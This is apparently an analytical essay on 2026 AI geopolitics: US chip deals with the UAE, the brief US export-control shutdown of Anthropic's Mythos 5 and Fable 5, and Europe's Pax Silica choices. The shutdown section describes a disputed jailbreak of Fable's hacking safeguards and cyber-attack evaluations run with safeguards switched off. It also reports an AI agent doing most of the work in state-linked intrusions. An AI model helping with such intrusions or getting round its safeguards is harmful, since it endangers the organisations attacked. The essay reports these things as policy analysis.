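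In July 2026, the Commerce Department formally promoted the UAE by moving it into Country Group A:5, a list of trusted partners, and taking it off two restricted lists, as Ata reports in *Major US boost for UAE*. The UAE was the first Arab country to get this status. It lets the country's government and approved companies buy many sensitive goods without individual licences, including some military items, satellites and equipment for oil production and nuclear power. In a separate decision, the department allowed the UAE government and selected companies to receive AI chips and servers without individual licences.

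The UAE gave up Huawei equipment and received Nvidia chips as part of a larger relationship in which the United States also protected it. The department's reasons for the promotion included the two countries' military partnership and the UAE's ability to advance American interests in the Middle East. American forces have long used an air base near Abu Dhabi. It is difficult to match each concession to a particular benefit.

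### Authority or trade with conditions

The arrangement looks like Lake's bargain in several ways. The UAE gave up some freedom to choose its suppliers and partners, and the United States supplied something the UAE valued. Some of the conditions closed off real opportunities for the UAE, since G42 had chosen its Chinese investments and presumably expected to profit from them. The exchange is also conditional on both sides, because Washington can withhold chips and the UAE can withhold investment.

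But sellers of dangerous goods often set conditions. A country that buys fighter jets usually promises not to resell them or let a rival inspect them, and few people would say that it has accepted the seller's authority. On this view, the UAE likewise accepted conditions to get the chips and kept its freedom on nearly everything else. It chose to build one of the world's largest AI campuses, joined BRICS, which includes China and Russia, in 2024, and still trades heavily with China.

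Lake's idea of residual control helps separate the two interpretations. In ordinary trade, the buyer gets most of the right to decide what the agreement leaves open, but Washington keeps that right when it comes to AI chips. The rule of November 2026 applies to data centres "wherever located", including those in the UAE, which had been promoted four months earlier. An Emirati company that wanted to rent a thousand H100s to a Chinese customer would therefore need an American licence, even if it had bought the chips before the United States unilaterally imposed that requirement.

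Washington decides who may use American AI chips in the UAE and what equipment may be placed near them, and it has some influence over the UAE's export laws and investments. This authority makes the relationship more than ordinary trade, but the hierarchy is narrow. Washington does not choose the UAE's ministers or its oil policy, so the relationship is far from dependency on Lake's scale.

It is harder to judge whether the UAE accepts that the United States has a right to give these commands. Its minister of state, Saeed Al Hajeri, described the promotion as international recognition of the country's export controls and a sign of its status as a trusted partner. Any government would describe concessions to a foreign power that way, so his statement is weak evidence that the UAE accepts American authority. An offer of equally good Chinese chips in large numbers would be a better test. If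 the UAE still refused Chinese customers after such an offer, it would be because it valued its whole partnership with the United States or thought the American demand legitimate. It has had no such offer so far, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 unless Huawei gets foreign memory chips.

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, are more relaxed about this kind of dependence. The two Accenture researchers argue that sovereignty over AI is a matter of degree, since even the United States and China rely on others for parts of the supply chain, and that governments should manage dependence instead of trying to end it. Their model has a planner choose a level of openness, *O*, between 0 (complete self-reliance) and 1 (full participation in international networks). The benefits of openness grow more slowly as it rises, while the cost of exposure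 to foreigners grows at a steady rate. If the budget does not limit the choice, the best level is

*O* = (1 − *α*)*g* ÷ (*λp*) − 1 ÷ *k*

where *α* is the weight the government puts on sovereignty, *g* and *k* describe the benefits of openness, *p* is the cost of exposure and *λ* is how much the government worries about that cost. With invented values of *α* = 0.5, *g* = 1, *k* = 4, *λ* = 1 and *p* = 0.8, the best level is 0.625 − 0.25 = 0.375. If the cost of exposure falls to 0.5, it rises to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. A government that trusts its suppliers should therefore be much more open than one that does not.

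Singh and Sengupta apply the model to the UAE and Saudi Arabia and recommend a middle level of openness with safeguards. This is sensible general advice, but the model treats the cost of exposure as fixed. When a country buys American chips, the US government sets much of that cost and can raise it after the data centre is finished. Ereli describes the danger better, arguing that a country aligning with one supplier gains compute now but gives up the chance to develop compute differently later.

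### Gulf money and energy

The UAE got better terms than Malaysia partly because it had more to offer. In March 2025 it promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, or about $140 billion a year across all industries. The five largest American cloud companies plan to spend between $600 billion and $700 billion in 2026, according to Rohozinski, so Gulf money is useful but not essential to the American build-out. Investing in the United States also makes Gulf states more dependent on Washington, which can freeze their assets there if relations break down.

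Energy may be the stronger card. AI data centres need enormous amounts of electricity, and the Gulf states have cheap energy and can build quickly. An H100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts, and a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips, so 50,000 H100s need about

50,000 × 0.7 × 2 = 70,000 kilowatts, or 70 megawatts

The Abu Dhabi campus is supposed to have 5,000 megawatts, enough for about 70 times the chip cap that the Diffusion Rule would have put on the UAE. This comparison slightly overstates the gain, because the old rule also let approved companies build outside the cap. Even so, the deal shows how much a country with power and money could gain by bargaining instead of accepting its rank. The drawback for the UAE is that American companies will control most of the chips on the campus.

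This fits the simulation by van Beek and colleagues, in which states that are more valuable to a leader give up less for membership. The UAE also benefits from American fears that it will turn to China, even though China cannot yet supply what the UAE wants. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA, but much of that money comes from foreign companies. Malaysia could lose the investment if the chips stopped coming, so it is more a reason to comply than a source of bargaining power.

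The UAE could lose its advantages. After the Iran war began in February 2026, Epoch AI warned that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. A war that cuts the UAE's income and makes its data centres look unsafe weakens its two main bargaining advantages and makes American protection more valuable.

If the UAE fell out with Washington, its chips would keep working at first, but it would lose future deliveries and, over time, repairs and support. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of AI supercomputers doubled about every nine months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, a system that matched the world's best when deliveries stopped would have a quarter of the leader's performance after 18 months and a sixteenth after three years. The government would have some time to look for other suppliers or repair the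 relationship. It would have much less time if it lost access to an American model running on its maker's servers.

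## June 2026: the United States cuts off two frontier models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American AI company, that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its two most capable models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, including Americans, and the controls lasted 18 days. A country that can no longer buy American chips can keep using the ones it has, but users of these models lost them in a single evening. Washington had shown that it could take a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, away from every country at once. But it had not told any other government to do anything, so the episode is a difficult case for a theory about which states command others.

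### From release to shutdown

Both models belonged to the Mythos family, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software. That skill helps attackers as well as defenders, so Anthropic had limited an early preview to roughly 200 organisations, including the US government, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reports that the preview programme, Project Glasswing, had reached health care, communications, power and water organisations in more than 15 countries.

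On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model: Mythos 5, for a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, for the public. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected.

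On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. At least five other companies called too. Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

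The letter required a licence for access by any foreign person, which in export law includes everyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident of the United States. It made no exception for allies or for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users but kept its older models running.

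| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public in most countries | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | More than 100 American companies and agencies |
| 1 July | The public in most countries | American organisations, with most partners abroad still waiting |

### The disputed jailbreak

The government believed that the jailbreak exposed the hacking abilities that Fable's safeguards were supposed to block. David Sacks, the White House's former "AI czar", said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official as saying that export controls were a last resort after hours of begging the company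 to cooperate.

Anthropic thought the danger was small. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic also objected to the process. It had said publicly that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent procedure set out in law, and the letter gave no details of the security concern.

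Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, and several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities as Fable. In one case Fable had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tried could do that too, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If these results are right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get elsewhere, including from China.

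These were Anthropic's own tests, and it had a lot of money at stake, but people outside the company mostly agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic shared the Amazon report, told Axios that the response seemed far out of line with the research. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the restrictions. *The Anthropic episode*, by Christakis, cites press reports that some of the officials involved also came to regard the report as misleading. The alarm was probably greater than the evidence justified, though officials had less than a day to assess it.

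### The terms of restoration

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption covered the foreign employees of Anthropic and these institutions. A French engineer at an approved American company could therefore use the model, but the French government could not.

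Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

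Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often. The company promised designated government partners expanded early access to its most advanced models, as well as staff and computing power for testing them, which gave the government a say in future models.

Not everyone abroad regained access when the controls ended. According to Information Age, an Australian technology publication, Australian security agencies had received a preview of Mythos only about two weeks before the ban, and in early July they had regained Fable but not Mythos. Anthropic was still coordinating with Washington over its other international partners. The EU had sought access to Mythos before the order and was no closer to getting it. Some early testers had kept the older preview throughout.

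By this point Mythos was formally free of export controls, but Anthropic was still working with the government to decide which foreigners should have it. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes the administration as blocking allies from the most powerful models while the planned expansion of Glasswing abroad continued. Informal approval seems to have replaced the licence, and it is harder for an ally to challenge because there is no published rule.

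### When is using a model an export?

The June order was the first American export control on the use of an AI model. Earlier controls had covered chips, and the Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have added model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so sending them abroad is like shipping a machine. But Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the weights of a model like Fable never leave its maker's servers, so a user in Toronto sends a question to those servers and gets an answer back.

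The order contradicted the Commerce Department's own view, which it had also applied to rented chips, that remote use is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions that took this view, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Industry had relied on them, and they were still on the department's website. In January 2026, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export law. Mayer Brown infers that Congress thought the department lacked the power to control remote access, though the department had acted as if it already had that power.

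The department used an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for a particular transaction and takes effect without public consultation. As legal grounds, the department cited its power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and its controls on goods that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Yet the order applied to all foreigners, so even a Canadian programmer in Ohio could not use the models without a licence.

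The order also relied on the deemed export rule. If a company in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreigner there, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that this rule is hard to apply to Fable because a release normally means revealing the technology itself, such as a program's source code. Someone who chats with Fable never sees its weights or design.

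The government could reply that letting people use a model lets them extract some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival company asks the model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But a skilled engineer can sometimes work out an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, and export rules still do not treat giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export. Rozenshtein suggests that the government could instead treat dangerous answers as controlled technology, because they may contain information needed to build or use other controlled items. That argument would better support blocking certain answers than blocking a whole model.

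Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, arguing in part that it went beyond the powers Congress had granted (Stanciuc 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). No ruling had appeared by early December. The controls ended a week after Legion filed, so the court may never have to decide whether they were lawful.

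Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. This probably made commercial sense, but it let the government get its way without having to defend a legally weak order in court. An order of this kind can have its intended effect long before a court rules on it.

### Why withdrawal works faster than a chip embargo

Export law developed around separate transfers of identifiable items, as Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes, whereas a hosted model is a continuous service. A government that expects a chip embargo can stockpile chips, but a customer of a hosted model can save only the answers it has already received. A hospital could keep the list of software flaws that Mythos found in May, but it could not use the model to look for new ones in July.

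The immediate damage of a cutoff depends on how good the next-best model still available is. In June the loss was fairly small for most people because they could switch to Anthropic's older models or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It would have been much larger if Washington had withdrawn every advanced American model.

A British and American government assessment in July gives some idea of how much larger. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports its results for Kimi K3, a new Chinese model whose maker planned to let anyone download the weights. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, about 60 per cent of the 28.5 that the leading American models managed. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards,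 so ordinary customers would see a different gap. Still, a country relying on Kimi K3 would have had a usable substitute, though one that failed most of the hardest tasks.

Access can also be restored quickly. Fable came back the day after the controls ended, whereas missed chip deliveries can take years to replace. A leader could therefore apply pressure by cutting off a hosted model briefly and repeatedly, which would make little sense with chips. But repeated cutoffs would push customers towards other suppliers, as they have with dollar payments.

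### A revocable privilege or a hasty response

Woodward and Rogoyski, researchers at the University of Surrey, think the order showed that access to frontier AI is "a privilege granted by the producing state", which can withdraw it within days, even from allies. A contract offers little protection, because the supplier cannot refuse a legal order from its own government. Plans for coping with a supplier's failure did not cover this case, because Anthropic was still in business and its models still worked.

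Woodward and Rogoyski connect this to national defence. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used one of its AI agents against about thirty organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. If attackers have such tools, defenders will want them too, and a country that another state has cut off will have to manage with weaker ones. Woodward and Rogoyski regard the exposure as a growing problem more than an immediate emergency, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software.

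Woodward and Rogoyski's best historical parallel is satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. That possibility was enough to persuade Europe, a US ally, to build Galileo, while Russia revived its own system and China built another. The parallel is limited, though, because by their own figures the cost of leading-edge AI models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. If a frontier model costs $1 billion to train today, its successor three years later would cost between $8 billion and $43 billion. Europe could build Galileo and then maintain it, but it would have to keep building new AI models at ever greater expense.

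Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, thinks Europeans drew the wrong lesson. US officials had heard about a jailbreak, wanted the model offline quickly and used the only tool they had. If Washington wanted to coerce its allies, it could do so with less harm to its own most profitable companies.

Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, makes the same case in more detail. The administration reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model from everybody, which suggests that it was not trying to single out Europe. But officials had no obvious power to order a complete withdrawal. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than to making them stop. Export law could be used at once, but its restrictions depend on nationality. On this account,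 the order named foreigners because it relied on export law, and its practical result was the complete withdrawal officials had wanted from the start. Christakis still criticises Washington for neither consulting nor warning its allies.

The evidence favours this account of the motive. But Woodward and Rogoyski's argument is about what Washington can do, so it does not depend on hostile intent. A power cut with an innocent cause still shows a customer that they have no other supply. Christakis accepts that the dependence is real and extends well beyond Europe, so the two sides disagree less than their language suggests.

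Reiners also reports that when Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, visited Washington after the shutdown, his first request was for guaranteed access to American chips and models, which he did not get. This refusal is the strongest evidence against complacency, because it was not a rushed reaction to a phone call. Reiners concludes that Washington wants its allies to stay loyal to American technology while keeping the right to use its dominance when convenient.

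The argument that a shutdown hurts the United States too much may also weaken. In June Anthropic could not separate Americans from foreigners, so Americans lost the models too. *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect customers' nationality and citizenship. If AI companies learn to sort users this way, a future order could cut off foreigners without affecting American customers. The company would still lose foreign revenue, but the order would be much easier to defend at home.

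### An order to a company

The US government gave its order to Anthropic and asked no foreign government to do anything. Neither Australia nor France could have regained access to Mythos by changing a policy. Lake measures authority by counting commands, and by that measure the June order added nothing to American authority over other states. It was not control over them either, because it made no demand that they could obey or refuse.

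Similarly, the Soviet oil cut of 1981 revealed how much East Germany depended on Moscow but was not a command. The evidence that Moscow commanded East Germany comes from other events, such as Honecker's postponed visit to West Germany.

The June order did show that Washington has an effective means of punishment and can use it within hours. That could make its later demands more persuasive, even unspoken ones. A government that relies on American models to protect its power grid might soften its position in a trade dispute because it remembers June 2026. This would be control without an explicit order, but it would be very hard to detect, since the government would have other reasons to avoid a quarrel with the United States. Better evidence would be a specific American request, backed by a threat to withdraw models and followed by a policy change that the government had not wanted.

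The June order covered more countries than almost any other order the United States has issued, but it was a single prohibition, and it applied to other states only as customers. It only required foreigners to do without two models. Earlier dollar sanctions had gone further, driving European companies out of Iran against their governments' wishes.

### Firms or states

Anthropic had exercised some of this power before the government did. It had chosen which power companies and hospitals abroad could use Mythos, and by early June its choices affected organisations in more than 15 countries. Weymouth (2025) argues in *Digital Disintegration* that a handful of companies hold authority of their own because they control the technical foundations of AI. Weymouth calls them "digital warlords" because, like warlords, they flourish where institutions are weak and set the terms on which others get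 scarce resources. States may contain them or win them over but cannot fully control them.

The June order is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of this claim. Anthropic refused a voluntary request on Friday morning and obeyed a legal order that evening, even though it thought the order was mistaken. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* concludes that government, not companies, will decide whether a model is too dangerous. That appears to be right, at least for companies under American jurisdiction.

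Yet companies influenced the decision at nearly every stage. Amazon's call prompted it. Because of Anthropic's technical limits, an order about foreigners became a worldwide shutdown, and Anthropic helped design the safeguards that ended the shutdown. The government had reason to settle quickly, because a long ban on a leading model might have damaged confidence in the whole American industry. Anthropic also needed a settlement because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026) observes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale.

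The answer therefore differs for Washington and for foreign governments. Washington can command Anthropic through ordinary domestic authority, much as it can tell Citibank whom to serve. A foreign government has no such authority and must deal with both the company and the American state. Before June, it might have thought a good contract with Anthropic was enough. Now it also needs Washington's goodwill, which the company cannot promise.

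Weymouth expected states to respond by forming "techno-blocs", alliances in which governments and leading AI companies jointly control access to important inputs and exclude outsiders. Members would contribute energy, money or markets and receive technology in return. The American deal with the UAE over chips fits this description quite well. Within days of the shutdown, the leading Western governments were discussing a similar arrangement for models.

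### Trusted partners and later controls

The leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), a club of large wealthy democracies, met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June. On the first evening several delegations raised the loss of Fable and Mythos with American officials, mainly Lutnick. They discussed letting "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models despite the restrictions. Arab News quotes a diplomatic source as saying that these partners could be countries or companies. On the last day executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google joined the leaders for a working lunch. The G7 Research Group describes it as the first such session that heads of AI companies had attended.

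The talks produced no agreement. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* describes them as exploratory. If Washington approved whole countries, their governments would have to meet its conditions, which might include export controls or limits on Chinese equipment, as they did for the UAE. If it instead approved individual companies, it could deal directly with a French bank or a Japanese power firm, and the French and Japanese governments might have little say.

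Either scheme would be closer to hierarchy than the June order was, because an ally that accepted conditions in return for access would be making the kind of bargain Lake describes. Allies might still prefer published conditions to the present uncertainty. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls American policy on these models volatile, and a state can hardly comply with demands that keep changing.

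Washington also extended its influence to other companies. On 2 June, ten days before the order, President Trump had signed a separate executive order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days with advanced models before release. That executive order expressly created no licensing requirement, but an administration official told Axios after the shutdown that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration. HSF Kramer doubts the review is really voluntary when the government can impose export controls on a company overnight.

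At the government's request, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was not quite the process the company thought optimal, but OpenAI complied without the government having to send a letter. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* describes the result as a de facto licensing regime, in which American authorities decide which models reach the general public, which stay banned and which go only to approved users. According to Reiners, by October American controls on frontier models had only tightened since the G7 meeting, and the EU still had no promise of access.

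## Europe's choices: an American AI bloc, its own capacity or Chinese open models

Eleven days after Washington cut off Fable and Mythos, a senior EU official travelled to the United States to sign up to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership for securing AI supply chains. Earlier that month the European Commission had published a plan to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the Commission presents the two policies as compatible and expects international cooperation to contribute to the EU's "tech sovereignty". How much Washington can ask of Europe depends on Europe's alternatives, which are its own data centres, Chinese models and cooperation with other middle-sized powers.

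### What members of Pax Silica sign

The US State Department launched the Pax Silica initiative in Washington on 12 December 2025. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* lists representatives of Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Britain, Israel, the UAE and Australia at the launch, with Taiwan, Canada, the EU and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) as guests. By late June 2026 it had 24 members, including Argentina, Kazakhstan and Panama. The count is from its architect, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, as reported in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

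In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members affirm a shared commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security, and recognise that their economic security depends on a reliable supply chain. The Commission has confirmed that the declaration is a political statement with no legal force, as Tao notes. A government that ignored it would break no law. Washington has since offered its partners two more texts:

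| Text | Date | Signatories | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | From December 2025 | 24 members by late June 2026 | Secure supply chains for AI |
| Declaration on AI | June 2026 | Nearly three dozen countries | Growth-friendly AI policy |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | Ten countries | Protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure |

The declaration on AI commits its signatories to domestic policies that favor growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A country can sign it without being a full member of Pax Silica. Estonia signed while joining only as an observer, according to the Estonian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026).

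The San Francisco Declaration covers more than chips. Its "sensitive technologies" include software, materials and know-how, and its "critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy systems and digital platforms (凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进*, 2026). The signatories also agreed to draw up a joint list of AI technologies and supply chains that need more protection (Vinciguerra's *Pax Silica. Usa e alleati firmano l'intesa per una IA protetta*, 2026). The declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) mentions two modest sums, a proposed fund of $250 million and $50 million for a project to verify cargo in Panama.

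Washington has also tried to make the partnership exclusive. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Pax Silica* that a draft State Department letter, leaked in August 2026, warned 35 governments that had signed Pax Silica texts that they could not also join China's rival AI framework. This resembles the kind of ban that defines Lake's economic zone. But a draft letter is weak evidence of authority until some government gives up a Chinese offer because of it. The EU had no such offer to give up, since by 23 October it had not been formally invited to join WAICO, the AI cooperation organisation that China sponsors (EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica*, 2026).

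### How the EU joined

France was among the sharpest critics of joining and called Pax Silica an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to Euronews reporting cited by Tao. Some governments also wanted to know who would steer the EU's participation. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* reports that France asked the Commission to clarify the role of the Council, where the member states sit. On 3 June the member states' representatives approved accession without discussion, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026). The Commission published its technology sovereignty plan the same day.

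France had lifted its objections after receiving an informal assurance. According to Reiners, the assurance was that membership would not require the EU to copy American export controls on chips, for instance by restricting the machines that the Dutch company ASML sells to chipmakers. An informal assurance is easy to disown, but Washington let the Europeans join even though they had named a command they would not accept.

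The EU did worse on supply. It asked for guaranteed access to American chips and models but didn't get even an informal promise, so although it knew what it could refuse to do when it joined, it didn't know what it would receive. A trade deal in August 2025 had come closer to an exchange. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt technology security requirements in line with American ones, and the United States said it would "endeavour" to facilitate the exports once those requirements were in place. That is recognisably Lake's bargain, though the leader's promise was rather weak.

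The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* gives two readings of the decision to join. On one, Europe cannot make enough advanced chips by itself, so helping to write the bloc's rules from inside is the realistic form of sovereignty. On the other, Europe has tied itself to American technology and export controls in return for a say in a group that Washington leads. Events in November gave some support to the first reading. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that the United States wanted to widen Pax Silica into an economic security pact, and that EU countries objected to vague definitions, its terminology on superintelligence and the risk to their regulatory autonomy. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) names the ten original signatories, which include Britain but no EU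 member. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission expected to sign within days, but Bureaucracy Times still counted ten signatories on 3 December.

### Helberg's case against digital sovereignty

In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, Helberg argues that countries that try to build their own AI will end up poorer and further behind. He is criticizing the United Nations, which wants every country to have a minimum of its own computers, data and models, but his argument applies equally to the EU.

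Helberg begins with competition between companies. A company that copies an existing product enters a crowded market, where rivals push its profits towards zero. One that invents something new has the market to itself for a while. If forty governments each paid for a national cloud and a national model, most of these products would do the same things, in home markets too small to support them. By the time the products worked, the leading companies would have moved on to something better, and the governments would have spent billions on outdated technology.

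Helberg's example of a better approach is 5G, the current generation of mobile networks. The United States had no large manufacturer of the radio equipment, and instead of creating one it bought from trusted allies. Its companies concentrated on the cloud services, software and AI that run over the networks. Pax Silica is supposed to apply the same division of labour to AI, with one partner providing compute, another minerals and a third talent or capital. Each country would still keep what its companies and institutions learn from using the technology, which Helberg thinks is harder to copy than any model.

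*The Sane Insanity of Digital Sovereignty* (Kilcoyne, 2026) compares Europe's policies to a slow prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each player's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. If France reserves its public contracts for French cloud companies, Germany has a reason to do the same, and neither country's companies can then grow large enough to compete with Amazon. Kilcoyne also thinks mutual dependence protects Europe better than isolation would. GMF's *A Transatlantic Tech Partnership* quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, calling complete self-containment "unrealistic for any country".

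### The European reply

Reiners objects that Helberg never addresses why Europeans want sovereignty. They are mainly worried about losing access, and faster growth does not address that worry. In July, Helberg said the June curbs were meant to keep infrastructure safe (Seth 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*). Europeans can believe him and still want an AI supply that does not depend on how American officials assess a jailbreak.

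The Trump administration sanctioned Beti Hohler, a Slovenian judge at the International Criminal Court, for her work there. In *Europe is starting to break up with US big tech*, Von Thun uses her case to show how much of an ordinary European's life depends on American companies, from app stores to payment cards. A European bank, app store and card network might have protected her, but no amount of innovation by Slovenian companies would have.

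The 5G example also supports the Europeans better than Helberg allows. The United States bought from allies partly because it refused to rely on Huawei, the Chinese company that often sold the cheapest equipment. Congress provided nearly $5 billion to help small American telecoms companies remove Chinese equipment that mostly still worked. Washington evidently thought it was worth paying to avoid depending on a government it distrusted. European officials are making the same judgement about the American government, which they trust less than they used to.

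Most of them do not want the self-sufficiency that Helberg attacks, either. *Why Europe Needs Two Kinds of Digital Sovereignty* (Ballesteros, Laux and Lundblad, 2026) defines technological sovereignty as the ability to make meaningful choices without dependencies that lock a country in, and rejects isolation. The Commission ruled out "isolation, protectionism, or tech decoupling", as quoted in an article from the Washington International Trade Association. A June workshop co-organized by Stanford's CISAC found that governments generally regard full self-reliance as unfeasible and mostly want to manage their dependence.

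On this view, a European alternative is a kind of insurance, which can be worth buying even if it never makes a profit. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year of a cutoff that would cost Europe €100 billion, and a mediocre European substitute would halve the damage. The substitute is then worth 0.05 × €50 billion = €2.5 billion a year, before counting the bargaining power it brings. If the chance is only 0.5 per cent, it is worth €250 million a year, which would not pay for much AI capacity. So the two sides disagree partly about economics but mostly about how likely Washington is to cut Europe off.

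Helberg is right that forty national copies would be a waste, and his essay is most persuasive against small countries that want a frontier model for prestige. It is less persuasive as advice to trust the leader, because he promises partners that value will flow outward to them but also expects American companies to keep "the fat margins" and "the commanding heights of the global economy". A partner could reasonably ask what stops those companies, or their government, from raising the price later.

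### What European money can buy

The EU's European Tech Sovereignty Package of 3 June proposes a second Chips Act and a Cloud and AI Development Act, and includes an open-source strategy and a roadmap for AI in the energy sector (SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief*, 2026). The most concrete project is a set of "AI gigafactories", large data centres for training and running models. There will be up to seven, and the EU expects to choose their builders in early 2027, according to EconoTimes.

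The Commission has described a gigafactory as holding about 100,000 advanced AI chips, so seven would hold about 700,000. That would be a big step for Europe, but the preliminary plan for the UAE, a country of about 11 million people, involved up to 500,000 chips a year. In November, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, put the cost of the seven at about €30 billion, Xinhua reported. The five largest American cloud companies plan to spend that much about every three weeks in 2026. She also said that Europe needs at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty.

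The EU's envoy for industrial AI wants to raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 per cent by 2030. To see how hard this is, suppose that Europe has 5 per cent in 2026 and that the world total doubles every year. By 2030 the total will be 2⁴ = 16 times as large, and Europe's share has to triple, so Europe would need

3 × 16 = 48 times its present capacity

Better chips would supply some of that growth without new buildings. Even so, the Commission had earlier aimed to triple the capacity of data centres of all kinds within five to seven years.

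Most of the chips would also be American. Mistral, the French company that makes Europe's best-known AI models, trains on Nvidia hardware, although its largest shareholder is ASML. A gigafactory would put the data centre, the operator and perhaps the model under European jurisdiction. That would prevent a repeat of June 2026 for anyone who used it, but Washington could still block sales of the next generation of chips.

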